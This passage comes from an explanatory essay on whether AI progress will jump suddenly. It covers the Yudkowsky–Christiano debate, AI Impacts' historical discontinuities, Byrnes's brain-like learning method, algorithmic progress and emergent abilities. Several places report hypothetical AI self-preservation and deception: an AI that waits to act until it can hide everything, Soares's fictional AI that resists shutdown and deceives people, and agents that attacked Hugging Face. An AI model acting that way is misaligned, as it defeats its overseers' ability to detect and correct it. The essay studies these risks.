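Yudkowsky concedes that breakthroughs have precursors, and that after any fast takeoff people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that pointed towards it. An hour before physicists in Chicago had the first self-sustaining nuclear pile, they had one that was almost self-sustaining. But he doubts that the precursors will have had much effect on the world, or that anyone will have been tracking whichever measure turns out to have risen smoothly.

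Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper. In the year it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Researchers who later found the right measure would see that the AI's ability had grown at the same rate throughout, even though its effects had jumped.

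But Yudkowsky also expects jumps in ability. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. He said it contained little new technology, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. A system can share 95% of its design with its predecessor and still be much better at the task.

He sees another threshold in deception. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would wait to act until it could hide everything. Even if the ability to hide improved very gradually, there might never be a clumsy attempt as a warning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 don't fit this pattern well, because they acted even though they couldn't avoid discovery. But they weren't trying to take over, and a more calculating system might still wait.

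Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. The multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons will probably have none left after 10,000 generations if the factor is 0.999, but will have about 22 million if it is 1.001. By analogy, he thinks AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

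However, how suddenly a chain reaction grows also depends on how long each generation lasts. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second. If a round of AI improvement takes a month and multiplies ability by a factor of 1.001, ability grows by only 1.2% a year. Crossing the threshold would cause a sudden takeoff only if the rounds were very short or one advance took the factor well past 1. With monthly rounds and a factor of 2, AI would become about 4,000 times better in a year.

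Christiano argued that AI will overtake people as the main source of AI progress when it improves AI about as fast as they do, with abilities doubling in roughly a year. He saw no reason to expect AI to contribute little until it could double its abilities in ten seconds. But he thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or weren't able to, and then one day became willing.

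AI Impacts considers thresholds more generally. Smooth progress in boats can produce a jump in their value, because a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people put more effort into reaching a threshold when it is valuable. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second. Manufacturers making 100-metre-per-second guns would pay almost a hundred times as much to build the better gun. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. This reply applies only to abilities that customers want to buy, so it offers little reassurance about deception.

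Another argument is that AGI might *start high*, meaning that the first AGI might already be at a high level on some measure that matters. The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast, but it was already about 40 feet wide, because nobody had started with tiny aeroplanes. AI Impacts answers that people have usually pursued anything important by other means beforehand. An AGI that revolutionised the economy would therefore cause a jump in some older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and jumps in such measures are rare.

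The argument from *uneven skills* is that a machine must be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, by which time it will be far better than people at some parts. A car that is safe enough to drive itself might be superhuman at noticing bicycles, so the safety of cyclists could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But the group admits that some strengths are hard to use this way, since a computer's fast reactions are of little use to a person who is still steering. The speed of an AI that does research may also be of little use until it can work alone, if every result has to wait for a human to read it.

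AI Impacts gives short answers to several other arguments:

| Why AGI might bring a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Once one AGI exists, developers can quickly run a great many copies | The same is true of all software, and the copies normally replace something only slightly worse |
| Overtaking humans is a threshold in its own right, because humans dominate the world | People differ in skill and machines overtake them at different tasks at different times |
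| AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, may have been a jump in playing several games with one system | One case wouldn't say much about AGI, particularly if few people had been trying to improve on that measure |

The group found none of its arguments strong enough to raise the chance of a large jump above the very low rate for technologies in general. It still considers the question open, partly because many people who have thought about it disagree.

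### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares named the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training the "sharp left turn". He guesses that some team's AI will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. He thinks it probably won't need special training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without first evolving into better rocket engineers. He also thinks self-improvement could happen but isn't necessary for such a jump, because humans outstripped the other animals without knowing how to redesign their own brains.

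He expects safety training to fail at the same moment. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and so humans evolved hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. Their new abilities worked in many kinds of unfamiliar situations, but their behaviour no longer appeared to match the "goal" of evolution.

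Soares explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a logical structure, much as the rules of arithmetic apply to both apples and bricks. He argues that nothing similar moves an AI's goals towards the ones its developers intended. An AI with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, so as its reasoning improves, it becomes more likely to find a way around the training that made it accept shutdown.

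In his example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains its AI on video games. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game and gives good answers to moral questions, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. Its reasoning works just as well in new fields, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown and is willing to deceive people to do it.

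This story combines a jump in generality with a failure of safety methods to transfer. If generality grew slowly, the failure would presumably show up first in systems too weak to do much harm. Soares himself notes that people can foresee such failures and adjust how they train AI systems, which natural selection couldn't do.

Others also dispute the claim that safety methods will fail. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the argument, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than ability. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomously AI will act and how much people will supervise it. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

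Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) again uses evolution to argue that training won't reliably give AI the goals its developers want. The book's argument depends less on a jump in ability, because its claim that people will get only one real attempt at controlling an AI able to kill everyone could be true even if AI reached that level gradually.

### Byrnes's new learning method

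Byrnes also believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, but he thinks language models lack it and will never get it. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning method that works more like the human brain. He predicts a jump in ability relative to inputs, because the new method would need far less computing power and research than today's methods.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units. He regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm, and the instructions for building it fit into a rather small genome. Nobody yet knows how it works. People took up farming, science and rocketry with this one design. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely with a few hours' practice. Byrnes expects future AI to learn new jobs the same way, whereas most forecasters assume that people or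 other AIs will have to adapt it to each job.

He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Once the new method was clearly relevant to AGI, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research (at most, fifteen people working for two years). By his estimate, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He thinks the step would take between zero and two calendar years, with zero as the low end because a single training run might be enough to reach superintelligence.

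He expects such a short interval because of how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early but may struggle to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. For most of its development, language models would do everything better, and few people would take an interest in it. By the time it could compete with them, few obstacles to superintelligence would remain. Developers could then make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

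This takeoff doesn't need AI to improve itself. Byrnes refers to a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. *AI 2027* reaches a fast takeoff by assuming an enormous increase in optimisation power, while Byrnes does so by assuming that recalcitrance is low with the right method.

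Smooth progress in language models is little evidence against this view, because Byrnes expects the jump to come from a new method. This also makes his forecast hard to test until that method arrives. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are available, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as useful ideas that people could have had years earlier. Wheeled suitcases are an imperfect comparison with AI, though, because they never had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for them.

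A stronger objection, from a comment under the post, is that a simple idea can still take years to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research to reach their present state. Early versions of the new method would probably be inefficient, so developers would first make them work on huge clusters of chips and combine them with language models or imitation. AI that automated much of AI research would then arrive more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

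The commenter also reads AlphaZero differently. The commenter estimates that it took 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman at Go, or from about 2 to 7.5 standard deviations above the median player. For AI that has reached the level of top humans, the commenter expects each tenfold increase in computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power. Developers could cross such a gap quickly only if they started with a small fraction of the computing power available to them.

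Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), expects a new method to start roughly where language models stopped and then improve at about the same rate. Companies have little reason to risk a new method while the old one still works. If language models stop improving, companies will try the alternatives they already have until one lets progress continue.

He also thinks such a method could come soon, based on a rule of thumb called Lindy's law: something that has lasted t years has a t ÷ (t + s) chance of lasting at least another s years. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

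But one of Alexander's points also supports Byrnes. ChatGPT came five years after transformers, and most of that time was spent scaling up. A new method could use today's enormous data centres, so the same process might take months. If the method worked much better than language models at that scale, the ability of the best available AI could jump, even though weaker versions of the method had come first in the laboratory.

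### Where the 2021 debate stalled

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their exchange looking for a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve steadily and greatly speed up programming before anything catastrophic happened. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would quickly reach a starting value below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

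Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't easily use profits as a test, because neither expected anyone to appear from nowhere with a hugely profitable AI. Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back commercial products. They also disagreed on how to measure progress. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

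They did make some progress on investment. Christiano argued that a small team can leap ahead only in a neglected field. He thought AlphaGo broke the trend because Go programming had moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected companies to have invested trillions by the time AGI arrives, leaving few easy gains to find. Yudkowsky answered that spending on a field often misses the approach that matters, and that the Wright brothers' aeroplane owed little to the world's total spending on travelling machines. Their disagreement is about how far one developer could get ahead of the others as well as the jump in ability, and it depends on whether people will recognise the approach that leads to AGI before someone has done most of the work.

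The debate stalled over the core of generality. Christiano asked whether graphs of AI performance would look distinctive when a model reached it. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive system might not stand out on existing tests and might instead improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring. Christiano thought the idea was "bonkers" and wanted to bet on it, but Yudkowsky couldn't win such a bet until the world was about to end. They later settled for a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

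Since then, AI has sped up programming and AI research in much the way Christiano described. That supports his view, but only modestly, because Yudkowsky's view allowed for it too. Suppose this outcome was 80% likely on Christiano's view and 40% likely on Yudkowsky's. Someone who began with equal confidence in both would now favour Christiano's by two to one.

### What would count against a jump

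Yudkowsky said that if world output grew by 10% in a year because AI had become so widespread, Christiano's forecast would seem to be coming true. The absence of such growth is only weak evidence for a jump, since slow adoption would also explain it. Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that he would be mildly surprised if AI was a pretty big deal ten years later but there was still no AGI.

AI Impacts lists what would make it take a jump more seriously. It would give more weight to the argument about a single algorithm if it learned that intelligence is an unusually simple invention and that simple inventions cause jumps. A large jump in recent AI progress would also count, provided that people had already been working to improve the measure that jumped.

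Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them. He said in advance that AI learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions would not reassure him, though it reassures others. He admits that, inconveniently, most of the early warning he expects is evidence that people have already seen, so those who remain unconvinced may stay that way until it is too late.

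Byrnes has made the prediction that could most clearly be proved wrong. He says that language models will never become autonomous researchers comparable to humans, or found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If the Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and his colleagues forecast arrives and is a language model, Byrnes will have been wrong about what these models can do, and superintelligence might arrive without the new method that he expects to cause the jump.

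## How often technologies have jumped in the past

AI Impacts found the arguments for a jump unpersuasive, largely because jumps seemed so rare in other technologies. When it wrote that assessment, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress. Its fuller investigation, last substantially updated in April 2020, found 88.

### The search for jumps

According to AI Impacts, the researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for historical data on measures that each invention should have affected. For a stronger fishing hook, this could be the hook's strength, its yearly cost or the number of fish one hook can catch. They left out many suggestions for lack of data.

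They then worked out how many years early each new record came. When they couldn't tell whether a trend was linear or exponential, they leaned towards exponential, which usually makes a jump look smaller because an exponential trend already predicts growing gains.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. "Robust" jumps are those that clearly depart from a well-established trend.

| | More than 10 years | More than 100 years |
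|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 | 12 |

The 14 robust jumps of more than a century's progress came from ten events, including the first Egyptian pyramid, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Some of these events caused jumps in more than one measure. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

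### An aeroplane and an antibiotic

One of the ten events was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed the fastest ocean liners did not average until about 1909. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could cross it without stopping. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean.

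Steady progress in the speed and range of aeroplanes produced a jump when their range passed a threshold. Someone who had followed aeroplanes as well as ships could have predicted it. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile of 1957, which cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that coasts most of the way has to fly extremely fast to get that far, so the first one to cross an ocean was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin.

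Penicillin looked like an equally good candidate, so the researchers checked its effect on syphilis in the United States. They found no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing deaths between 1916 and 2015. Deaths fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Penicillin was one of several big improvements in quick succession. Patients already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", which cured those who took it about as well but was much more unpleasant. Before that, doctors had used mercury and had deliberately infected patients with malaria.

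### What the base rate can and cannot show

The researchers looked for jumps, so their figures overstate how often an ordinary trend has one. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. But some trends cover only a short period and may have had jumps that nobody counted.

The rate of jumps also depends on whether it is measured against time or progress. A trend had a robust jump of more than a century's progress about once every thousand years on average, which would make one in the next decade very unlikely. But such jumps supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend. If AI research is about to fit decades of progress into a few years, the share of progress is the better guide, because calendar time would be a poor measure of how many advances researchers will make.

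The choice of measure matters even more. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six tracked how well a product did its main job, and these had two jumps, neither more than a century ahead of trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and put ship size roughly 400 years ahead of its exponential trend. It lost money for years and never filled its holds. A curve that grows faster than an exponential fits the earlier ships better, and against that curve the jump was only 11 to 13 years.

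The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of about two thousand years' worth of progress in the speed of sending a short message. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, though, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

These results fit Christiano's view that jumps mostly happen in things nobody is trying hard to improve. But they support it only weakly, since six trends is a small sample and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

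AI Impacts also left out measures that start from zero, and whether a new ability starts from zero depends on what came before it. AI Impacts could include the 1919 flight because people had been crossing the Atlantic by ship for centuries. If the researchers had measured only non-stop flights, the record would have started in 1919, with nothing earlier to compare. An AI that earns money can be compared with older ways of earning it, but there is no such record of machines deceiving the people who test them, so the base rate is almost no guide to how strong that ability will be when it first appears.

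It is also unclear how closely AI resembles the other technologies. The investigation included only two AI trends, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was only two years old.

People who expect a jump find nuclear weapons the most worrying precedent. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace suggests several possible reasons: a new source of energy, a sudden and enormous investment, a threshold in the chain reaction, and physicists understanding the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. AI already receives enormous investment,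 so a jump is less likely to come from a sudden rise in spending. A late discovery is still possible, and Byrnes expects one.

### Doublings of world output

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff can be tested against history too. AI Impacts looked for any time when world output had doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found one apparent case and one probable case:

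- Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Output doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, and had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000. At the rate of growth just before this period, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

The second case coincides with the beginning of farming. The industrial revolution sped up growth enormously, but it isn't on the list because output had already doubled at intermediate speeds. This agrees with Hanson's finding that the move to industry was smoother than the move to farming.

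If AI doubled world output within one year before any four-year doubling had occurred, it would be the first such break in about five thousand years, but not the first ever. That makes Christiano's threshold a reasonable test of whether AI is changing the economy unusually abruptly. The historical record is poor evidence about whether AI will cross that threshold, because it contains only a few great accelerations. The figures for ancient output are also sparse guesses, and AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

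### Why small steps add up to a smooth curve

The history of AI algorithms may be the most relevant. If their past progress came from many small improvements, we should expect future progress to be fairly smooth, or more erratic if it came from a few large ones.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that AI companies often find improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. He guessed that overall progress was about a factor of 4 each year.

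Suppose all of that came from steps of 1.2. Because the gains multiply, the number needed each year is

log 4 ÷ log 1.2 ≈ 7.6.

Each step would equal about seven weeks of progress. If all the progress came from tenfold steps instead, one would arrive every 20 months on average, and each would be a jump equal to 20 months of progress. If those steps arrived at random, more than half of all years would have none.

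If a year brings n independent steps of similar size on average, the total grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The variation is therefore about 1 ÷ √n of the total, which is 36% for the small steps and almost 130% for the tenfold ones. With a hundred steps a year, it would be 10%. Hanson's argument from small innovations relies on the same arithmetic.

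The steps must be independent, however. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at about 30 degrees above absolute zero. They tried similar materials, and by 1988 they had raised the record to about 125 degrees. These steps came in a burst because they all followed from one discovery. Grace found that this was common. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump in AI might therefore be the start of faster progress, rather than a single gain followed by a return to the old rate.

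In a fast-moving field, a step must also be very large to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standards. If training efficiency improves by a factor of 4 a year, a ten-year jump would require a single idea that made training about a million times as efficient.

### The steps in AI's own algorithms

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Grace found in 2013 that algorithms for chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem had mostly improved incrementally, in fairly smooth curves over years.

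Language models may have had a bumpier history. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training them 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2, and their combined effect was much smaller than the product of their separate effects.

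The exception was the transformer, which began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the much larger models of 2023. They also calculated the effect of Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide computing power between model size and training data.

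| Source of improvement | Gain in efficiency by 2023 | Share of total gain, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

They conclude that progress was "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". It looked smooth because developers increased their computing power about fourfold each year, so the benefit of one invention appeared gradually. A series of ever-larger models with the same modern design becomes about 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but no more efficient when measured against ordinary transformers.

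At the scale of 2017, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM. That gain equals about four years of progress at the rate implied by the earlier estimate, a factor of about 2.8 a year, but that rate includes the transformer's own contribution. Everything else in the table produced a 2.6-fold gain, or only about 9% a year, and at that rate the transformer's gain equals fifty years of progress.

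The figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the study for extending results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the difference in slope between the two designs by 25% gave total gains ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder method gave a much wider range. In every version, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain.

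They also ran no experiments on training data, which may have improved in smaller steps. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, which should make the total smoother. But the study starts two years after the transformer appeared, so it leaves out the largest step, and its models were too small to show gains that appear only at scale.

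The two studies are compatible. One large invention came first, followed by years of smaller improvements and rapid growth in computing power. Computing power may have mattered most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that increased scale alone would explain more than the entire rise in top scores between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

Past smoothness is therefore weaker evidence against a future jump than it seems, especially if developers can try the transformer's successor at today's scale straight away. They might not recognise its potential beforehand, since an idea that works best in large models may look unimpressive in a small test. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough computing power to exploit them, so a sudden leap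 in algorithms would raise AI's abilities only as fast as companies could add chips.

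## Whether particular abilities appear suddenly

Developers usually track a model's training by its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as they add computing power, a trend researchers have measured across more than seven orders of magnitude. But scores on the tasks people want models to do, such as arithmetic, programming and exams, don't always improve as smoothly.

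### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for instance, got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Four- and five-digit sums required a model trained with about 13 times as much computing power.

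Some techniques also worked only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only if its training had used at least about 10²³ operations. Training to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but made a model with 68 billion better. A researcher who had tried this training only on small models would have had good reason to give up on it.

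Poor results on a language test called Word in Context misled GPT-3's developers. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and they suspected that its basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same kind of design and about eight times as much computing power.

Wei and colleagues also cautioned that better training data can lower the model size at which an ability appears, and that tests that give no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, small models gave the right answer a higher probability as their size increased, even though their scores barely changed.

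### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this second caution explains most of the examples. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right multiple-choice option the highest probability.

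Their explanation starts with an answer that consists of L pieces, such as the digits of a sum. If the model gets each piece right with probability p, and the pieces are independent, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L,

expected number of wrong pieces = L × (1 − p).

As p rises, the first quantity stays near zero over much of the range and then climbs steeply, while the second falls in a straight line. The table applies the formulas to a task with 50 steps, all of which must succeed.

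| Reliability per step | Expected failures in 50 steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 92% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 94% | 3 | 4.5% |
| 96% | 2 | 13% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

A researcher who counts failed steps sees steady progress from five to a half, while a customer who only wants finished tasks sees a product that almost never works become one that usually does. The completion rate still passes through every value in between, so neither column contains a true jump. As the success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, each gain of two points nearly triples the completion rate, so the completion column would also look fairly steady on a logarithmic scale.

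Small tests make the change look more abrupt. If a test consists of 100 such tasks, a model with 90% reliability per step will score zero about 60% of the time, and so look no better than a model with no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on many more arithmetic problems than earlier researchers did, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also rescored Google's LaMDA models with a measure that gives credit for probability placed on the right answer, and the sudden gains disappeared. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

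Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real steps are rarely independent, and a capable system can also correct its own mistakes. Suppose an AI still gets 10% of its steps wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of those mistakes. Its effective reliability per step is then 99%, so better checking alone would take it from finishing almost none of its tasks to finishing most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues give forecasters a good reason to examine more than a model's overall score. A company worried that its model might carry out a 50-step cyberattack would learn much more from the model's success at each step than from a series of failed attacks. But a customer or victim is affected by the completed task, so the change is just as abrupt for them even if someone could have predicted it.

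### Thresholds that better scoring does not remove

Continuous scoring doesn't make every ability improve smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two large collections of exam questions to test copies of models saved during training. It scored them on accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On all three, performance began to improve only after loss had fallen below a certain level. Someone predicting exam scores from loss would therefore need to know that level, and results from weaker models wouldn't reveal it.

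Chance also affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might see either a sudden leap or a steady climb, depending on the random starting points.

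The split remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score, so the scoring rule had not created it. They also found a real threshold in the number of layers. Models with a single layer were perfect at the lengths they were trained on but failed at longer sums, however wide they were. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, well before most runs succeeded.

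They then tried Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models. They reset the final layers 80 times, each time retraining the model on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter version again split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the task every time. The models were mostly learning a modest skill, how to answer in multiple-choice format.

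If the chance of learning a skill rises from 10% to 90% as models grow, the average over many runs can rise smoothly. But a developer can't afford to train its largest model 80 times. It trains the model once, and the model either learns the skill or doesn't. A dangerous skill that is absent after one run could still appear in the next, even with the same data and settings.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness within single training runs. The experiments used five sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. Abilities appeared sharply, at unpredictable times, when a model learned the attention patterns needed for a task (roughly, which earlier words to use when predicting the next one). This is direct evidence against the assumption that every ability grows smoothly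 during training, though only for narrow skills in very small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts much of Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism but also reports abrupt changes, based on measurements of what happens inside the models.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The experiments show that some thresholds are real, but they give little evidence of how large a jump to expect in the biggest models. A sudden gain in general ability would require a great many skills to depend on the same missing piece, as the argument from a core of generality assumes they do.

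### Jumps on single benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at the test's release in March 2026, with a score of 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

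A rise of 62 points in under six months is extremely fast, but the July result lies almost exactly halfway up that rise. The rise therefore doesn't break the condition in Google DeepMind's safety plan that no ability should go from complete failure to reliable success in one step. AI Impacts' formula can't be used to measure the rise in years, because the test had no earlier trend.

On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. This was 37 points higher, without further training. Shah and colleagues had worried that outsiders might find new ways to get more out of a finished model, and on at least one test, changing the software around the model made a large difference.

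Scores also rise quickly when a test covers a narrow range of difficulty. Suppose AI ability rises by one unit a year and a test's questions all have difficulties between 4.9 and 5.1. The score will go from zero to 100% in about ten weeks. If the difficulties range from 0 to 10, the same rise in score will take ten years. Test designers often choose questions just beyond the reach of current models, so scores on their tests tend to stay near zero for a while and then rise steeply.

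Scores on mathematics tests have risen this way several times. In 2024, AI companies were still reporting scores on school word problems, according to an account from inside OpenAI that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reposted. Models then mastered a standard set of high-school problems, then a harder American contest, and by July 2025 they had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

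Research problems came next. That July, the best score on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected and slightly smaller set. The following month OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Progress on any one of these tests looks like a sudden breakthrough, but across the whole series models climbed quickly from one level to the next.

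### Releases and development

Progress on the 50-step task can also look more sudden to customers than to the developer. If the error rate per step falls from 10% to 1% over a year, by the same proportion each month, a developer who tests every three months will see completion rates of 0.5%, 6%, 20%, 41% and 61%. A customer who gets a new model once a year will see only the 0.5% and the 61%.

This difference is reassuring about developers' chances of noticing a dangerous ability in time. It is less reassuring for governments and other outsiders, who may have to respond to a year's progress at once. In at least one case, the public heard about an ability before it could use it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal score from an experimental model and, as Willison records, did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

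A model's abilities can also surprise its developers. People at a leading AI company usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but according to the OpenAI account, the Olympiad result used recently developed techniques and surprised many of the company's researchers.

### The Olympiad bet

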